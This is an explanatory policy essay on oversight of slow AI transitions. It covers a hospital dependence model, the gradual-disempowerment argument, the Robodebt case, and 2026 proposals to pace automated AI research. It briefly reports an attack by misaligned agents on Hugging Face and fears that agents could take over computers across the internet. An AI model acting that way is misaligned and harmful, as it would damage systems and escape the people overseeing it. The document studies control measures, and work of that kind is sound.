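Most powers to halt an AI system depend on an incident, such as a death, a large loss or a breach of the rules, and a slow change may never include one. In the ten-year hospital example, a buyer retires, the supplier closes its telephone line and other hospitals do much the same, but nobody takes a step that a halt order could name. Nobody is in charge of the whole change either, because each hospital runs its own purchasing and the supplier decides about its own telephone line. Meanwhile, the wards depend more on the agent each year, so switching it off does more damage, and the hospital may not notice the last year in which it could still go back.

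### When going back costs more each year

Suppose the agent does a constant 10 units of harm a year through high prices and badly chosen stock. Going back to human buyers would cost 20 units today. That cost grows by 30% a year as experienced staff leave, so after *t* years it is 20 × 1.3^*t*. By going back, a hospital would avoid 100 units of harm if it counts the next ten years, but 40 if it counts only the next four.

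| Year | Harm that year | Cost of going back | Worth it over ten years? | Worth it over four years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 44 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 10 | 97 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 10 | 125 | No | No |
| 10 | 10 | 276 | No | No |

On the ten-year view, the intervention window closes when the cost of going back reaches 100, after ln 5 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 6.1 years. A monitor that tracks harm would show no change, because the harm is 10 in both year 6 and year 7, so the hospital needs to track the cost of going back. A manager who looks only at the current year's budget would never go back, since even at the start it costs 20 to save 10.

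If the harm were twice as large, the window would stay open only 2.6 years longer, because the cost of going back doubles in that time. Slowing the growth of that cost to 10% a year would help much more, keeping the window open for about 17 years. The hospital might achieve that by keeping two buyers in practice and ordering by phone one day a month.

The 30% is invented, and the cost of going back sometimes falls, for example when new software makes it easier to change supplier. A hospital that is unsure whether the agent does any harm also has a reason to wait and find out. But if it eventually goes back, it loses 16 units by waiting the first year, 10 from the harm and 6 from the higher cost of going back, so someone should use that year to find out whether the agent is doing harm.

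### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies, arguing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence these systems by withholding their work, money or support, as well as by voting. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, the need for people shrinks, and people lose much of that influence.

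The state is a clear example. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil have less reason to, and a government funded mostly by automated companies might behave similarly. If AI systems also did the work of its police and officials, it would have less to fear from people striking or refusing to carry out orders.

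Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, they become less able to resist losing it in others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, and AI systems that produce much of the news and entertainment can shape what people think of automation. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending the result. A company or country that refuses to automate falls behind those that do, so each step makes sense to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose their influence permanently, and regard that outcome as an existential catastrophe. They do not claim to have a full solution, but they propose measuring how much influence people still have in each area, limiting the influence of AI where it grows too large, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests.

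Good advice from AI systems helps only where people have some means of acting together on it. This weakens the objection that, if everyone had a faithful AI adviser, it would warn them of the trend and recommend how to vote or bargain. A faithful adviser to a single hospital would still recommend automating if every other hospital were saving money that way.

Another objection is that people can have influence without being needed for work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. The reply is that votes and property depend on a state that enforces them, and states have so far needed most of their citizens. But many states protect people who contribute nothing to the treasury, which weakens this reply. It is also hard to test, because no state has yet been able to manage without its workforce.

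Past automation is also somewhat reassuring, since the right to vote spread widely while machines took over much of the work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those machines created other jobs that only people could do. Their argument depends on AI systems eventually leaving few such jobs.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. People can already observe delegation and growing dependence, but the claim that a society could never recover its influence is much more speculative. The evidence is therefore a good reason to measure dependence and keep alternatives in working order, which takes few resources, but a poor reason for a general halt.

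### Robodebt: five years of warnings

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used a simple automated calculation and no AI in the modern sense. It is unusually well documented because a Royal Commission questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its report in July 2023.

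Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only the income for the year, so the software divided the annual figure by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax record showed A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

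Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Social Services looked after policy and the law, and the Department of Human Services ran the scheme. The Commission's report allows the main warnings to be dated:

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials in that department | Oppose the plan until Parliament changed the law |
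| February 2015 | A briefing mentioned that the plan would need legislation | Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Ask why the proposal to Cabinet then said that it needed none |
| From December 2016 | Recipients and journalists reported false debts | Alan Tudge, minister for human services, and the department | Suspend the demands and check that they were lawful |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided that averaged income did not prove a debt | Human Services | Appeal to get a binding ruling, or stop averaging |
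| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found no legal basis for averaging | Social Services | Have the advice completed and act on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government | Stop, as it did eight weeks later |

The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question, a finding he rejected. Social Services never had the 2018 advice finalised. The tribunal's decisions bound the department only in the case at hand, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one person after another could win without affecting anyone else's debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised how the department treated people, but did not find the scheme unlawful. The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, and the Commission found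 that the departments had misled it during the investigation.

Litigation ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, took up Madeleine Masterton's case in early 2019. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed most of what the court had to decide. The lawyers then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato, and the government gave in. It announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful on 27 November, almost five years after the first legal warning.

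Anyone running the scheme could have stopped the letters in a day, and ministers and senior officials had the authority to order it, but they also had reasons not to. The government had counted on the savings in its budget, and each month of demands added to the refunds it would owe if the scheme proved unlawful. By the time a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. Refunds could not repair all of the harm. The Commission also heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving demands.

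Robodebt is only a partial guide to slower changes. The scheme had a start date, identifiable managers and a rule that a court could test, and journalists were reporting the harm within months of its full launch. Even so, warnings took five years to stop it, so they would probably be less effective against a change that has no managers and breaks no law.

### Making someone answer a slow warning

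One remedy is to set a threshold in advance and name the person who must act when it is crossed. For example, the head of Human Services could have been required to suspend the demands once more than 5% of challenged debts turned out to be wrong. Setting the threshold early avoids arguments about what the figure means once it looks bad. But whoever runs a scheme can manipulate the figure. A department can keep its court losses low, for instance, by quietly dropping every debt likely to reach a court. Someone independent would therefore have to check a random sample that includes debts nobody has challenged.

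Permission to run the scheme could also lapse on a set date, as credentials and emergency orders do. An official asking to renew Robodebt in 2018 would then have had to produce a finished legal opinion rather than the draft. A review date works less well once people depend on the process. By year 7 the hospital cannot let the agent's permission lapse, because nobody else can order the dressings. The first review must therefore come while the alternative still works, and each renewal should require a test of that alternative, such as a day of ordering by phone.

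Robodebt's warnings mostly went to people who could keep quiet about them, so a duty to answer in public would probably have helped most. If Human Services had been required to publish a response to Carney's first decision within 30 days, it would have had to appeal, stop averaging, or explain why it was doing neither. Officials could evade such a duty by giving routine replies, or misleading ones like those the departments gave the Ombudsman, so it would need a named official to sign each answer and a penalty for false statements. The duty should also apply only to warnings from certain sources, such as courts, auditors and an organisation's own lawyers, or there will be too many replies for anyone to read.

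When several organisations share a process, someone has to be able to act across all of them. The Commission recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. If that body could only make recommendations, like the Ombudsman, it could not halt a process itself. A power to order halts would mean that its mistakes affected every organisation at once, so it should start with light measures, such as limiting new demands while it investigates.

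### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. If a model could design and build its own successor without people, that would be *recursive self-improvement*. This process may take only a few years, but it has the features of a slow transition. No single model marks the point at which people lose track of the research, and each company decides only for itself. A company whose staff have stopped doing certain work by hand will find it harder to go back to doing it that way.

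On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

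*Pacing* is a loose term, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI systems above a specified level of capability. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find that the statement rests on three claims, each open to dispute. These are that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to slow down is a good way to reduce the risk. When Anthropic gave a similar warning in June, some critics doubted that models were close to building their successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes the first claim more plausible, but that is still well short of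 full automation. Fist and Khan conclude that governments should prepare now, with measures that would do little harm if the risk turned out to be small. As in the hospital example, they want to keep going back from getting harder while people find out whether they need to.

### Capability checkpoints

In September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce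 the danger.

His second step, after outside evaluators, was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a *capability checkpoint*. If a model shows a certain ability, such as breaking into software on its own at a given success rate, its developer must obtain specified safety certifications before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, the kind of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

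A checkpoint is a threshold fixed in advance that takes effect before a model is in use. It would therefore fill part of the gap in the companies' own frameworks, as long as someone other than the developer decides whether the model has passed. Perez notes that pacing would still not settle who may stop a system that is already running.

### Objections to pacing

Companies have good reasons not to slow down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer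 that all slow down but each does better by racing.

A joint agreement would solve that problem but might be illegal in the United States. Holland & Knight explain that antitrust law treats a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose, so a safety argument would probably not make it legal. The companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable, but then they would be racing again. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. If Congress imposed the limits by law, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

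Critics also distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that competition is pushing companies to be careless, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that costly rules would protect large companies from new competitors. It adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes an analyst who thinks the essay protects a reputation for safety that investors were about to pay for.

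These are good reasons to keep Anthropic from writing the checkpoints or choosing who applies them, but weaker reasons to have no checkpoints at all. Amodei himself wants regulation that covers companies unwilling to cooperate. Limiting the rules to the few companies that train the most powerful models would also protect most newcomers.

Measurement is a harder problem. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's idea of an international speed limit on self-improvement with the nuclear treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and the SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where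 an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

Within one country the problem is smaller, because auditors can read a company's records of what each chip was doing. Between rival countries, it may determine whether any agreement is possible. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so reliable inspection could be enough to let them pause. In another, the side that is behind speeds up as soon as the leader pauses. More inspection would not help in that case, which in the model ends only when the side that is behind comes to think a catastrophe would do more harm.

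### A waiting period and a limit on computing power

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

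The waiting period would matter more as research got faster. Suppose each new model takes six months to build and needs the previous one's help. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about nine months and cut the pace by a third. If AI shortened the building time to one month, the same wait would make the cycle about four months and cut the pace by three-quarters. However fast research became, a company could produce at most about four generations a year. But the rule would not limit how much more capable each generation was, and a company might avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps and calling none of the results a new model.

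Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the plan is far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports much of the outline but doubts that the audits would have any force, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. A ninety-day waiting period would be similarly weak unless someone tests the model during it and can extend it when the results are bad.

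Recommendations that California Governor Newsom released in November would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. Al Bayan adds that the state could restrict that computing power if its use carried catastrophic risks. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the state's power more broadly, as the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

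Computing power is easier to measure than a rate of self-improvement, and regular disclosure would give officials a yearly record, which slow changes usually lack. If the share used for automated research rose from 10% to 60% in two years, officials could see the rise before anything went wrong. Companies would dispute what counts as automated research, since an engineer may use the same model to work on both a customer's product and the next model. A fixed limit would also allow more research over time, as more efficient software gets more out of the same chips, so the state would have to review the limit regularly.

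### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the six companies agreed that those training and releasing frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings could in time be used to discuss checkpoints.

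Earlier support for Amodei's plan was also limited. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary promises; under way at Anthropic |
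| Monitoring, audits and a board committee | The six companies in the accord | Voluntary |
| Six-week delay in training | Anthropic | The company's own decision |
| Capability checkpoints shared by several companies | Nobody | Proposed |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | Nobody | Proposed for a federal law |
| Disclosure and limits on computing power for automated research | Nobody | Recommended to California's legislature |
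| Ban on AI too powerful to control | Nobody | A bill in Congress |

A company can drop every measure now in force without breaking a law about AI. The California recommendations need legislation, as UA.News points out, and a law would take time to draft, pass and put into effect. If companies come to depend on automated research as quickly as Amodei expects, a limit that would be easy to obey today could be hard to obey by then. California could first ask companies to report their computing power, which would be a small burden and would show how fast that dependence is growing.
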